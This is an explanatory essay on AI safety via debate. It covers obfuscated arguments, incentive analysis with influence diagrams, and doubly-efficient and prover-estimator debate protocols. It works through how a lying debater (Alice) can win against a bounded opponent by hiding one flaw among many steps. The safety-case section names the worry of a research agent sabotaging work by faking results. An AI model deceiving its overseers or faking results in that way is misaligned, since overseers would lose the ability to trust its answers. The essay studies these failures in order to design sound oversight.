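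Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The reply was that this works and is close to how one would probably run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't get beyond the complexity class MA. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the difficulty: a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge, but far too long for the system to produce in a form that a person can judge.

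### Knowledge that has no argument behind it

By the time of the interview, Barnes was no longer working on debate. Rule changes had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but Barnes had come to think that this problem needed a completely different approach because of how models come to know things. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite a challenge to either figure. Neither debater remembers the data in that detail, so an honest model with a good intuition would be in the same position as Bob in the RSA debate, asked for facts it could not feasibly recover.

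Christiano had already suggested another way to get at such knowledge. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposes that people, and not the network, should decide how lessons from old data apply to new cases. Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, so a network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Instead of training a network to label the pictures directly, one searches for written instructions z that maximise

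log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who has read them would assign to the correct label y for picture x. The sum runs over all the labelled pictures. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the data as well as the rule about white pixels, and people find it far more plausible. People then use the chosen instructions to label some of the new pictures, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

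Barnes calls this a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Nobody knew how to search efficiently through long texts, or whether text could express what a model knows about a subject like protein folding. The instructions might also be too long for a person to read. Barnes hoped to solve that with amplification or debate, which would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Christiano had at first pictured a z much bigger than a neural network. In a later comment on the original post, Christiano reported having moved away from that idea, partly because of arguments in another post. The reader who had asked about it took those arguments to be about obfuscation.

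## Why the influence diagram does not show the failure

An influence diagram records what each agent wants and what it sees. The honest debaters in the physics experiments wanted to find the flaw and could see the argument, but they couldn't work out where the flaw was. Whether a diagram can show this difficulty depends on how one infers incentives from it, and the published tests for incentives are precise enough to check with a small example.

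### Two tests for incentives

*Agent Incentives* contains tests for several kinds of incentive, two of which are relevant to debate. Each test has a definition that uses probabilities and rewards, and a graphical criterion that uses only the arrows in the diagram.

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. That is, the highest expected utility any policy can reach is larger with an information link from X to the decision than without one. In the paper's example, a program predicts applicants' grades at an imaginary university where grades depend on education and education depends on high school, so knowing the high school helps. Gender has no effect on grades there, so knowing it doesn't help. The graphical criterion gives the same answer without any numbers. With the link from X to the decision in place, one holds fixed the decision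 and everything else the agent sees, then checks whether a path that can carry information still connects X to the utility.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a way to increase its reward. For example, a recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Suppose the user saw the same posts but had the opinions that some other selection of posts would have produced. If this swap changes the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The paper suggests rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The opinions are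 then no longer on such a path, so the incentive disappears.

A path in the diagram shows only that some choice of probabilities would produce an incentive, although a missing path rules the incentive out for every choice.

*Agent Incentives* proves both criteria for diagrams with one decision, and debate has at least two. But one can study one debater by holding the other's policy fixed. Gal and Pfeffer (2014) explain in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* that once an agent's strategy is known, a chance node that follows the strategy can replace the agent's decision.

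In the single-step diagram, an arrow runs from Alice's argument to the judgement and another from the judgement to her reward. She can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the judgement, and so can Bob. If Bob argues second, a path also runs from her argument through his reply to her reward, so she may gain by influencing what he says. Her argument can have value of information for him, because it affects the judgement even when the question and his reply are fixed.

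These results are sensible, and they are the same whether or not Bob can find a flaw, because no arrow in the diagram represents his ability to find one.

### A claim with a thousand leaves

A made-up example shows how much the influence diagram leaves out. Alice defends a false claim. She splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true, splits each of those into ten more, and then splits each of the resulting 100 into ten. This gives 1,000 leaves, exactly one of which is false. Bob reads the argument and names a leaf. The judge has time to check only one leaf and checks the one Bob named. If it is false, Bob gets 1 and Alice gets 0. If it is true, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0. As in any obfuscated argument, Bob knows the claim is false.

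An unbounded Bob works out which leaf is false and names it, but a bounded Bob who can't tell the leaves apart picks one at random.

| | Unbounded Bob | Bob who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he names the false leaf | 1 | 0.001 |
| Alice's average reward for lying | 0 | 0.999 |
| Alice's reward for a true claim with true leaves | 1 | 1 |
| What lying costs her | 1 | 0.001 |

The two columns have the same graph and differ only in Bob's policy. The probabilities of each verdict given the two arguments are also the same, because the judge follows the same procedure for whatever leaf Bob names.

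Alice still does slightly better by telling the truth, but the penalty for lying is only 0.001. Lying may be the better strategy if judges find the false answer even a little more appealing than the true one, or if the true answer takes more work to find.

A more suspicious judge wouldn't help. Suppose the judge thinks at first that Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false leaf, and that nothing else about the argument gives this away. The checked leaf turns out to be true. That was certain to happen if the argument is sound, and had a 99.9% chance of happening if it isn't, so

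P(sound | true leaf) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50025

The debate has moved the judge from 50% to 50.025%. The judge would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw at least once (the smallest n for which 1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95). A judge who ignored Bob and checked the leaves in order would be certain to find it within 1,000 checks.

Changing how the judge turns the check into a verdict doesn't help either. If the judge accepts an argument with probability a after finding the leaf true and b after finding it false, then the judge accepts sound arguments at rate a and flawed ones at rate 0.999a + 0.001b. The difference is 0.001(a − b), which can't exceed 0.001 because a and b are probabilities. For example, a strict judge who rejects half of all arguments with a true leaf also rejects half of the sound ones. In October 2026 researchers proved a more general limit of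 this kind.

The closest published example to this one is a question that Kovařík and Carey call unfair. Its answer is "yes" only if K features of the world all have the value 1, which they do. To prove this, the honest debater must reveal all K features, while the liar only has to avoid revealing them, so the honest debater can lose if there are too few turns. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a false claim of the same form is easy to refute however large K is, because the honest debater sees the whole world and can reveal a feature that is 0. The honest debater could therefore refute Alice's thousand-leaf lie in one move.

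Kovařík and Carey also leave out false statements about features, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can test it. The judge in the thousand-leaf debate can also test any leaf, but Bob doesn't know which one to point to. Kovařík and Carey expect that debaters who argue imperfectly might produce new kinds of fallacious argument, and they leave this for future work. They suggest, for example, modelling it by giving two copies of a debating algorithm different amounts of computation. That would represent a strong debater against a weak one, but obfuscated arguments also defeat an equally strong opponent.

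### How Bob's difficulty disappears

This explanation is an inference from the published definitions. A policy can be any function of what the agent sees, so Bob's policy can be written as a table with a row for each argument Alice could write, giving the leaf he would name in response. One such table gives the false leaf in every row, and no policy does better against a lying Alice. The table counts as a policy however long it would take to compute, even if no one knows how to compute it. Both incentive tests compare optimal policies, so they apply to a Bob who already has this table.

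The single-step diagram also puts Alice's whole argument into one node, so it is the same whatever the argument's size or robustness. If the argument had ten leaves, Bob would catch one lie in ten by guessing. He would catch as many in a robust argument with 1,000 leaves, where 100 would have to be false before the conclusion failed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that random checks are enough for arguments that are small or robust. A judge needs to know whether an argument is either, and a single node doesn't show this.

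If a modeller treats Bob's problem as missing information and adds an information link that shows him where the flaw is, the link has no value for an ideal reasoner. Whether a leaf such as "91 is prime" is true follows from arithmetic, so an ideal Bob who has read the argument already knows which leaf is false. He earns 1 with or without the link, so its value of information is 0. The guessing Bob earns 0.001 without the link and 1 with it, so the link is worth 0.999 to him.

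Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe a similar gap using a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth $1 million, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. By the ordinary calculation, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because they don't make any secret number more or less likely. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million. Someone with time for 2²⁰ attempts is sure to open the safe with these digits, but would expect to gain less than a dollar without them. Halpern and Pass call this the value of computational information. Bob's position is stranger because, unlike the person at the safe, who hasn't seen the combination, he has read everything that determines where the flaw is.

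Another of their examples resembles the debate about RSA-2048. A player earns 100 for correctly guessing a secret number between 1 and 100. An informant multiplies two large primes, sends the player the product, and promises to reveal the secret number if the player can factor the product. If the player has unlimited computation, this conversation is worth 99, because the player's expected reward rises from 1 to 100. If factoring takes too much computation, the conversation is worth nothing or close to it.

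Information theory has a version of the same distinction. In Claude Shannon's theory, the amount of information that data carries about something doesn't depend on who reads the data, and no computation can increase it (the data processing inequality). It takes about 10 bits to pick out one leaf in 1,000, and by Shannon's measure Alice's argument already supplies all of them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the observer's limits, under which computation can create information. For a Bob who can only guess, the argument provides roughly 0 usable bits about the flaw, and a note giving the number of the false leaf provides about 10.

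*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies this idea to learning from data. An observer with unlimited computation can simulate a system exactly from its rules. A limited observer learns more by studying the patterns that appear when the system runs, even though the rules determine all of them. In these terms, an information link gives Bob the rules, and the optimal policy assumes he has also seen every pattern.

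### More rounds, or a hidden flaw

The obvious repair, drawing the debate in more detail, does not change Bob's odds of winning by guessing. In the more detailed diagram, Alice and Bob have three decisions each, and every decision has information links from all the earlier ones. Alice states ten subclaims, Bob picks one, Alice splits it into ten, and so on until they reach a leaf. An ideal Bob picks the false subclaim each time and wins. A guessing Bob has a one in ten chance of picking it in each round, so his chance of winning is one in 1,000.

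More rounds make Bob's task easier to describe. If he can recognise the false subclaim 90% of the time, he reaches the false leaf in 73% of debates, and lying earns Alice only 0.27. But no arrow in the diagram shows whether his success rate per round is 10%, 90% or 100%. The published debate diagram of 2019 already had several statements per debater, so condensing it didn't cause the problem. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, reports that some diagrams with several decisions still lack a complete test of which observations matter, but such a test wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would still be about optimal policies.

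Adding a node L for the location of the flaw is more effective. L takes each value from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and it has an arrow to the judgement but none to Bob's decision. Bob's observations then carry no information about L, so even his best policy wins only one debate in 1,000. The value of information test detects this, because an arrow from L to his decision would raise his expected reward to 1.

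This diagram shows the failure only because the modeller assumed that Bob can't find the flaw, and so left out the arrow from L to Bob. A modeller who thought Bob could find it would draw the arrow, and the rules of debate don't determine which assumption is correct.

The hidden node also misrepresents what causes the flaw. Without an arrow from Alice's argument to L, the diagram implies that the flaw would be in the same place whatever she wrote. Everitt and colleagues say that a path should generally run from one node to another exactly when an outside change to the first could change the second, so there should be an arrow from the argument to L. If the modeller adds it and fills in the true relationship, L becomes a fixed function of an argument Bob has read, and the ideal Bob again wins every time. The model keeps the failure only if its probabilities describe what Bob believes about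 the argument rather than what is true of it.

Halpern and Pass accept this consequence. Their models include what philosophers call impossible worlds, such as a state in which a prime number is not prime, because someone who can't do the calculation may consider such a state possible. This is a coherent way to model a bounded debater. But the modeller then has to specify how probable each impossible world seems to the debater, which again means specifying how good the debater is at finding flaws.

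### Limiting Bob's computation, or charging for it

One can also keep the graph and change which policies Bob can use. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish two traditions in game theory. One, which began with Abraham Neyman, limits how much computation a player can do. The other, which began with Ariel Rubinstein, lets players compute as much as they like but lowers their utility for doing so. Either approach gives a sensible account of the thousand-leaf debate.

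Suppose first that Bob can check t leaves privately before he names one. If he finds the false leaf, he names it. Otherwise he guesses among the rest. His chance of winning is (t + 1)/1,000. With 99 private checks he catches a tenth of Alice's lies, and with 999 he catches all of them.

Now suppose he can check as many leaves as he likes, but each check reduces his reward by c. Searching until he knows where the flaw is takes about 500 checks on average and raises his chance of winning from 0.001 to 1, so it is worthwhile if c is below about 0.002. A partial search is never his best choice, because each true leaf he rules out makes the next check more likely to find the flaw. If c is 0.001, he therefore searches to the end and Alice's lie earns nothing, while if c is 0.003, he guesses without searching and it earns 0.999. In general, he guesses without searching if c is above about 2 divided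 by the number of leaves. If Alice splits her claim one more time, this threshold falls from 0.002 to 0.0002.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops the charging approach into a general theory of games. Each player chooses a program, and the rewards depend on what the programs do and how complex they are to run. In one example, a player gets $2 for correctly saying whether a long number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. In traditional game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces the reward, the player should decline when the number is long enough.

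When this theory is applied to debate, a limit on running time may not restrict Bob at all if he chooses his program after reading Alice's argument. One of the thousand trivial programs that output "leaf 1", "leaf 2" and so on will name the flawed leaf, and it takes no time to run. Halpern and Pass discuss this problem for the prime-number game in their 2011 paper, and suggest that the player should either choose the program before seeing the number or be uncertain about which programs give the right answer. For Bob, this means that the limit has to apply to a general method for finding flaws, rather than to a program that happens to be right about one argument.

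A Nash equilibrium may also fail to exist. Halpern and Pass show this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which choosing at random carries a larger penalty than always playing the same move. Against an opponent who plays randomly, a player does just as well with a fixed move and avoids the extra penalty. But a fixed move is easy to beat, so no pair of strategies is stable. They prove that equilibria do exist under some natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty. This matters for debate because the 2018 proposal stated its hope for honest behaviour in terms of Nash equilibria. The theory is also idealised in that it penalises players for running a program but not for finding out which program is best.

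With either approach, the graph no longer determines how much lying earns, because the same nodes and arrows describe a debate in which it earns 0 and one in which it earns 0.999. Telling them apart requires knowing how many leaves there are, how many Bob can check, and how much effort each check takes him.

Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams keep a graphical form while allowing agents to act imperfectly. Each node in such a network is itself an influence diagram, and a special chance node determines which diagram an agent uses to make a given decision. This separates an agent's best response from the strategy the agent actually plays. In one of their examples, a baseball manager knows there is a 30% chance that he will give in to social pressure later in the game, and he takes this into account when deciding what to do now.

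For the thousand-leaf debate, one diagram would contain a Bob who responds optimally, and a second would replace his decision with a random choice of leaf. If Bob follows the first diagram with probability p, lying earns Alice (1 − p) × 0.999, or about 0.5 when p is one half. The network shows that Bob should name the false leaf and often won't, but the modeller has to supply p. Gal and Pfeffer also show that any such network can be converted into an ordinary influence diagram with several agents. So the ordinary notation could always express Bob's failure, if the modeller added the extra nodes and their probabilities.

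Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that agents remember everything. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) discusses limited-memory influence diagrams, which are useful because most systems can't store a different response to every possible history. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, show how to solve games whose players forget earlier events or lose track of whether they have already made a decision. Forgetting is easy to show in a diagram, since the modeller only has to remove an information link. But it doesn't capture Bob's limitation, because he remembers Alice's argument perfectly, and a forgetful player in these models can still work out everything that follows from what he does remember.

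### Incentives and ability

One could object that this asks too much of influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues wanted to compare safety proposals before getting into the details of training, and to describe the behaviour to expect from "increasingly intelligent agents". They couldn't have done this if each diagram had needed a full account of what every agent can compute, and they said in 2019 that bounded rationality isn't prominent in this kind of analysis. *Agent Incentives* describes its reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. Researchers can infer a system's incentives without knowing the quantities involved, but they can't tell from structure alone which of two incentives is stronger.

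Carey, who co-wrote both *Agent Incentives* and the 2019 game-theoretic model of debate, makes the same point about strength. Carey adds in the thesis that some questions "have little to do with incentives", and gives the example of whether an AI system can explain why it acted as it did when explaining would benefit it. Bob has this kind of problem, because he would gain by pointing out the flaw but isn't able to.

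The objection is a fair defence of the diagrams. They work well for a system that makes self-fulfilling predictions, where the danger comes from the system's incentives. In the thousand-leaf debate, the incentives are the intended ones. Even Bob, who is guessing, would earn more by finding the flaw, but he can't find it. An analysis that assumes perfect ability, as the 2018 theorem does, can't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

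It would be reassuring if real systems came closer to the ideal as they improved. That is plausible for a program that predicts grades, since a better program is closer to the optimal policy. But in a debate, both sides improve. A Bob who can check 99 leaves catches a tenth of the lies in a thousand-leaf argument. If he becomes able to check 999, he catches them all. But if Alice also improves and can split her claim once more, into 10,000 leaves, he again catches only a tenth.

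## 2023 and 2024: making Alice write out the whole argument

In the thousand-leaf debate, Alice can get away with lying if her argument is too long for Bob to check. In November 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules that prevent this. Alice must write out every step of a computation that people could check in full if they had the time. Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate, because both the judge and the honest debater need only limited computation.

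### Computations that people could check

The motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and checking that takes human judgement. But having experts read an entire contract to produce one training example would be far too expensive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such a task as a program with T steps. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps are questions for a person, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. They treat the answers as black-box judgement, meaning that anyone can ask a question but nobody can inspect how the person reaches the answer. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks real people, so training needs people to answer only the judge's questions.

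Debate uses two debaters because it relies on black-box judgement. A theorem from 1992 shows that a single prover with unlimited computation can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But as Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), such results need the computation in a precise mathematical form, and they don't carry over to computations that consult a black box. The 2018 debate theorem still holds for those computations.

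For a doubly-efficient protocol, completeness and soundness mean that the honest debater can win with probability above one half, whatever the other debater does. The honest debater must do this without using much more computation than the program itself takes, while the dishonest debater can use unlimited computation. Such a protocol makes telling the truth easier than lying, which Irving and colleagues could only hope for in 2018.

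### Finding the wrong step

Suppose that people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate then has three moves:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step of the program, ending with her answer.
2. Bob names one step and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge checks whether the step follows from those results, asking a person at most one question. If it follows, Alice wins, and if it doesn't, Bob wins.

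If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because a program whose steps are all right ends with the right answer. Bob finds a wrong step by running the program himself and stopping at the first result that differs from hers. All the earlier results agree, so her mistake must be in that step. Finding the flaw takes about as much computation as writing the argument, because Bob and an honest Alice each need to run the program once.

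This version uses a form of cross-examination, in which the judge can look up single lines of the transcript without reading the rest. Another version uses the 2018 halving method for long simulations instead. Bob can tell which half is wrong by running each disputed stretch himself. Each stretch is half as long as the one before, so all of his runs together take at most about twice as long as one full run. However, the judge has to check a snapshot of the program's whole memory in every round.

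### Why obfuscation fails here

Alice's lies about RSA-2048 relied on claims that neither debater could check, such as that the number has no factor below X. She can't put such a claim in a transcript as a single step unless the program can settle it in one. If the program tries every candidate factor, she has to write out every division, and there are far too many. If the program is a primality test, Bob can run the same test and find any line she changed.

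Alice also can't choose a confusing way to split up the problem, because both debaters receive the program before the debate starts. Unlimited computation doesn't help her either, since every transcript with a false answer has at least one incorrect step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to arguments that Alice devises herself. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, without saying how to find out. Alice first writes a plan and a justification for it. The fixed program then consists of checking that every step of the justification is clearly correct and carrying out the plan. This covers the problems in MA with black-box judgement added. Barnes and Christiano had given MA as the limit for bounded debaters, and the new protocols reach that limit with very little human judgement but don't go beyond it.

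The guarantee also relies on Bob accurately predicting what people would say about a step, since otherwise he can't tell whether Alice got it wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate the debaters' ability, and they leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

### When people disagree

Different people may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model an answer as what a randomly chosen person says. A step then has no single correct result, and Alice has to say how likely each result is.

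Take the caffeine question again. One instruction in the plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice claims that 75% of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. The debate handles this step as follows:

1. Alice states her probability, 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without having seen the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
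3. If the total is no higher than Alice's probability, the result of the step is "yes", and otherwise it is "no". Here 0.3 gives "yes", and Alice leaves the study out.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to object to her probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks a sample of people the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

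The shared random number solves the problem of noisy simulations, which the 2018 proposal left open. The total is random as long as either debater's number is random, so Alice can't choose the noise to suit her answer if Bob is honest.

Alice can still misstate her probabilities by amounts too small to detect by sampling. Errors as small as 1/T per step can add up over T steps to a large change in the final answer. The theorem therefore needs a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the program is to small errors. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by less than K × ε, for some fixed number K.

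For example, if 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 1% chance of being misrecorded, the expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most one percentage point. But if the program reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, its result is no better than a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a result is almost meaningless, because a single mistake reverses it.

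The theorems give the following resource requirements, leaving out constant factors. S is the memory the program uses, and l is the length of one question to a person.

| Debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | unlimited | polynomial | polynomial in T |
| Halving, people agree | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript, people agree | T log T | l log T | constant |
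| Full transcript, people disagree | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

When people disagree, the honest debater is only guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time. Holding 101 debates and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%.

The number of questions in the last row doesn't grow with the length of the program, but it can be enormous. With K equal to 1, the constants in the proof give a sample of about 20 million answers whenever Bob objects. The result describes how the required work grows and isn't a guide to how many people to ask in practice.

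The result in the last row also helps little with fragile arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 1,000 leaves are true. If the chance that a person accepts each leaf falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that they accept all 1,000 falls to 37%. Here K is about 1,000 and K² is about a million, so the judge would do less work by checking every leaf. In general, the theorem saves the judge work only when K is well below the square root of T.

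Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4, mainly to learn the language. The published code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves that the protocol gives the right verdict, but it measures time only by the number of questions put to the black box and leaves out memory use.

### The price is the length of the argument

These guarantees cover only arguments short enough to write in a form people can check, so doubly-efficient debate does not fulfil the 2018 hope of following one path through an argument far too long for anyone to write. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

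Brown-Cohen's 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives a reason to doubt that an AI system could reach a conclusion through steps that have no human-checkable version. Both human judgement and whatever the system does are computations, and computer scientists widely expect that any kind of computation can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. So a human-checkable version should exist and be only polynomially longer.

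But that can still be much too long. If the length is squared, 10,000 steps that another AI system could check become 100 million steps that a person could check, or a trillion if it is cubed. The full justification of a rule of thumb that a model learned in training might be as long as the training data.

The obvious remedy is to use the short version of the argument as a guide to the long one. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that the debaters can follow, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can follow. She writes the short version, Bob picks a step, and she expands only that one. Bob then picks a step of the expansion for the judge to check. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million, and more levels would reduce the writing further. Li and colleagues put the amount of work needed to use doubly-efficient debate on a full decomposition at about qᵈ, where q is the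 number of subquestions at each split and d is the number of levels, which comes to a trillion with ten subquestions and twelve levels.

This brings obfuscated arguments back. The debaters' rules of thumb sometimes give no answer, and an honest Alice would then write "I don't know". A dishonest Alice writes "yes" or "no" instead, and in the worst case exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong. If Bob picks any other step, she can expand it truthfully and win. To be sure of finding the false one, he has to expand all 1,000 himself, which again takes a million lines.

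Brown-Cohen explored a way for Bob to expose this bluff. In the debate about factoring, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she bluffs again, he can move the debate to the new number and win, because he knows its factors. If she replies "I don't know", he has to go back to her original argument.

For this to work, Bob must be able to create questions whose answers he secretly knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. Brown-Cohen found puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions for which this is impossible, because producing even one puzzle together with its solution is too hard. A reader also asked what would stop Alice from saying "I don't know" to the new question. The reply was that her ignorance would cast doubt on her claim to know the original answer only if the two questions could be shown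 to be about equally hard, and that nobody knew how to show this in a useful way.

In another exchange under the post, a reader suspected that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances, because the chance of error has to be spread across many leaves. The reply distinguished weak cases from strong ones. In a weak case, such as finding the best example of something, Alice may often know that more work would improve her answer, but Bob can win if he gets more time. Factoring is an unusual, strong case because there is nothing useful between finding no factor and finding one. Ruling out the strong cases would require showing that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol could use.

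### Saving the judge's time

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assumed debaters with unlimited computation, and showed that the judge has to read only a logarithmic number of bits. They estimated about 20 bits for a million-bit question.

Their method applies the full-transcript idea to the judge's own work. They describe the judge's procedure as a circuit, a network of logical gates that each combine two bits into one. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

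The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places the judge might look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits.

But these are bits of text. The paper leaves open how many human judgements would also be needed, and whether the result holds for bounded debaters. Bob can easily check the judge's circuit, because the judge's procedure is short, but he first has to find winning moves in the debate, which is hard. In the thousand-leaf debate, the judge needs only about ten bits to learn which leaf Bob has chosen, but Bob still loses 999 times in 1,000 because he doesn't know which leaf to choose.

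The judge may not need Bob if an argument is robust, meaning that random checks are enough to find a flaw. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, Alice predicts how humans would answer the questions in her argument and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all those answers, which stops her from changing them later. She proves that the answers lead to her conclusion, and the judge checks a random sample of them by asking people the same questions.

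Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that no protocol with a single prover can work efficiently for every computation that uses a black box. If a conclusion depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge would have to check them all. Bob is therefore most useful for fragile arguments, where someone has to find one error among many correct steps.

### What changes in the game

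A full-transcript debate has the same influence diagram as a single-step debate in which Bob argues second. Alice's transcript is one decision, and an information link means Bob sees it before he chooses a step. Bob had the same link in the thousand-leaf debate, where he guessed, so the improvement must come from something the graph leaves out.

The outcome of a debate depends partly on which programs the debaters have enough compute to run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a program, and Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her claim. When her claim is false, their theorem guarantees that Bob has a winning program that takes little longer than the computation under dispute, so limiting him to programs that fast still leaves him one that wins. In the debate about RSA-2048, the same limit would rule out every known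 winning program. The theorem shows that Bob's winning program exists, but not that training will find it.

The new rules also make Alice commit to every line before Bob moves, so she can't adapt the rest of her argument to his objection. Bob sees the whole argument and can compare each line with his own run of the program. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the support for a claim only after Bob challenges it, and most of the argument is never written.

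## 2025 and 2026: Bob estimates probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate training to make an AI system safe. One of the conditions is a solution to obfuscated arguments. The paper presents these conditions as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

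Their setting is an AI company that uses an agent for AI research. Developers send questions to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for about 12 hours, enough to replace one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate and continues the training while it is in use. The argument that this is safe consists of four claims:

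1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers to only a small share of questions.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. An agent with so few errors can't do unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has the judge consider every branch. They assume this procedure would give mostly correct answers. Debate should give the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work, but it won't if Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the full procedure would expose.

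In an online forum summary of work by its alignment team, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed four ingredients for a reward that trains the right behaviour: debate, assurance that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn high reward, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. For the third ingredient, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that had not yet been published. They were optimistic about it but listed the problem as open, and they thought their overall argument was not strong with current techniques.

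### The rules, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in a version dated July 2026. The protocol brings back recursive debate, so Alice doesn't have to write out her whole argument as she does in doubly-efficient debate. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of saying which part is wrong.

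Alice starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A computer then draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round that follows is about one claim, for which Bob has already given a probability:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
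2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His figure for one subclaim may depend on whether the earlier ones turn out true.
3. The computer draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand combines the draws into a result for the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
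5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge assesses the remaining subclaim directly, and this verdict replaces the random draw. The stake grows by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

The earlier rounds check whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives a claim 60%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 90%. If Alice said "too low", she gains 0.3 times the stake on average, and no human has to judge anything.

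### A hidden flaw that earns nothing

In the thousand-leaf debate, where Alice splits her claim into ten parts three times over, her lie earned 0.999 because Bob had to name the one false leaf. Under the new rules, he can give these probabilities instead:

| Claim | Bob's probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Alice's original claim | 0% |
| Each of the ten subclaims | 90% |
| Each of the ten parts of the subclaim she picks | 99% |
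| Each of the ten leaves below the part she picks | 99.9% |

With these figures, Bob honestly reports what he knows, which is that the original claim is certainly false and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of its ten parts.

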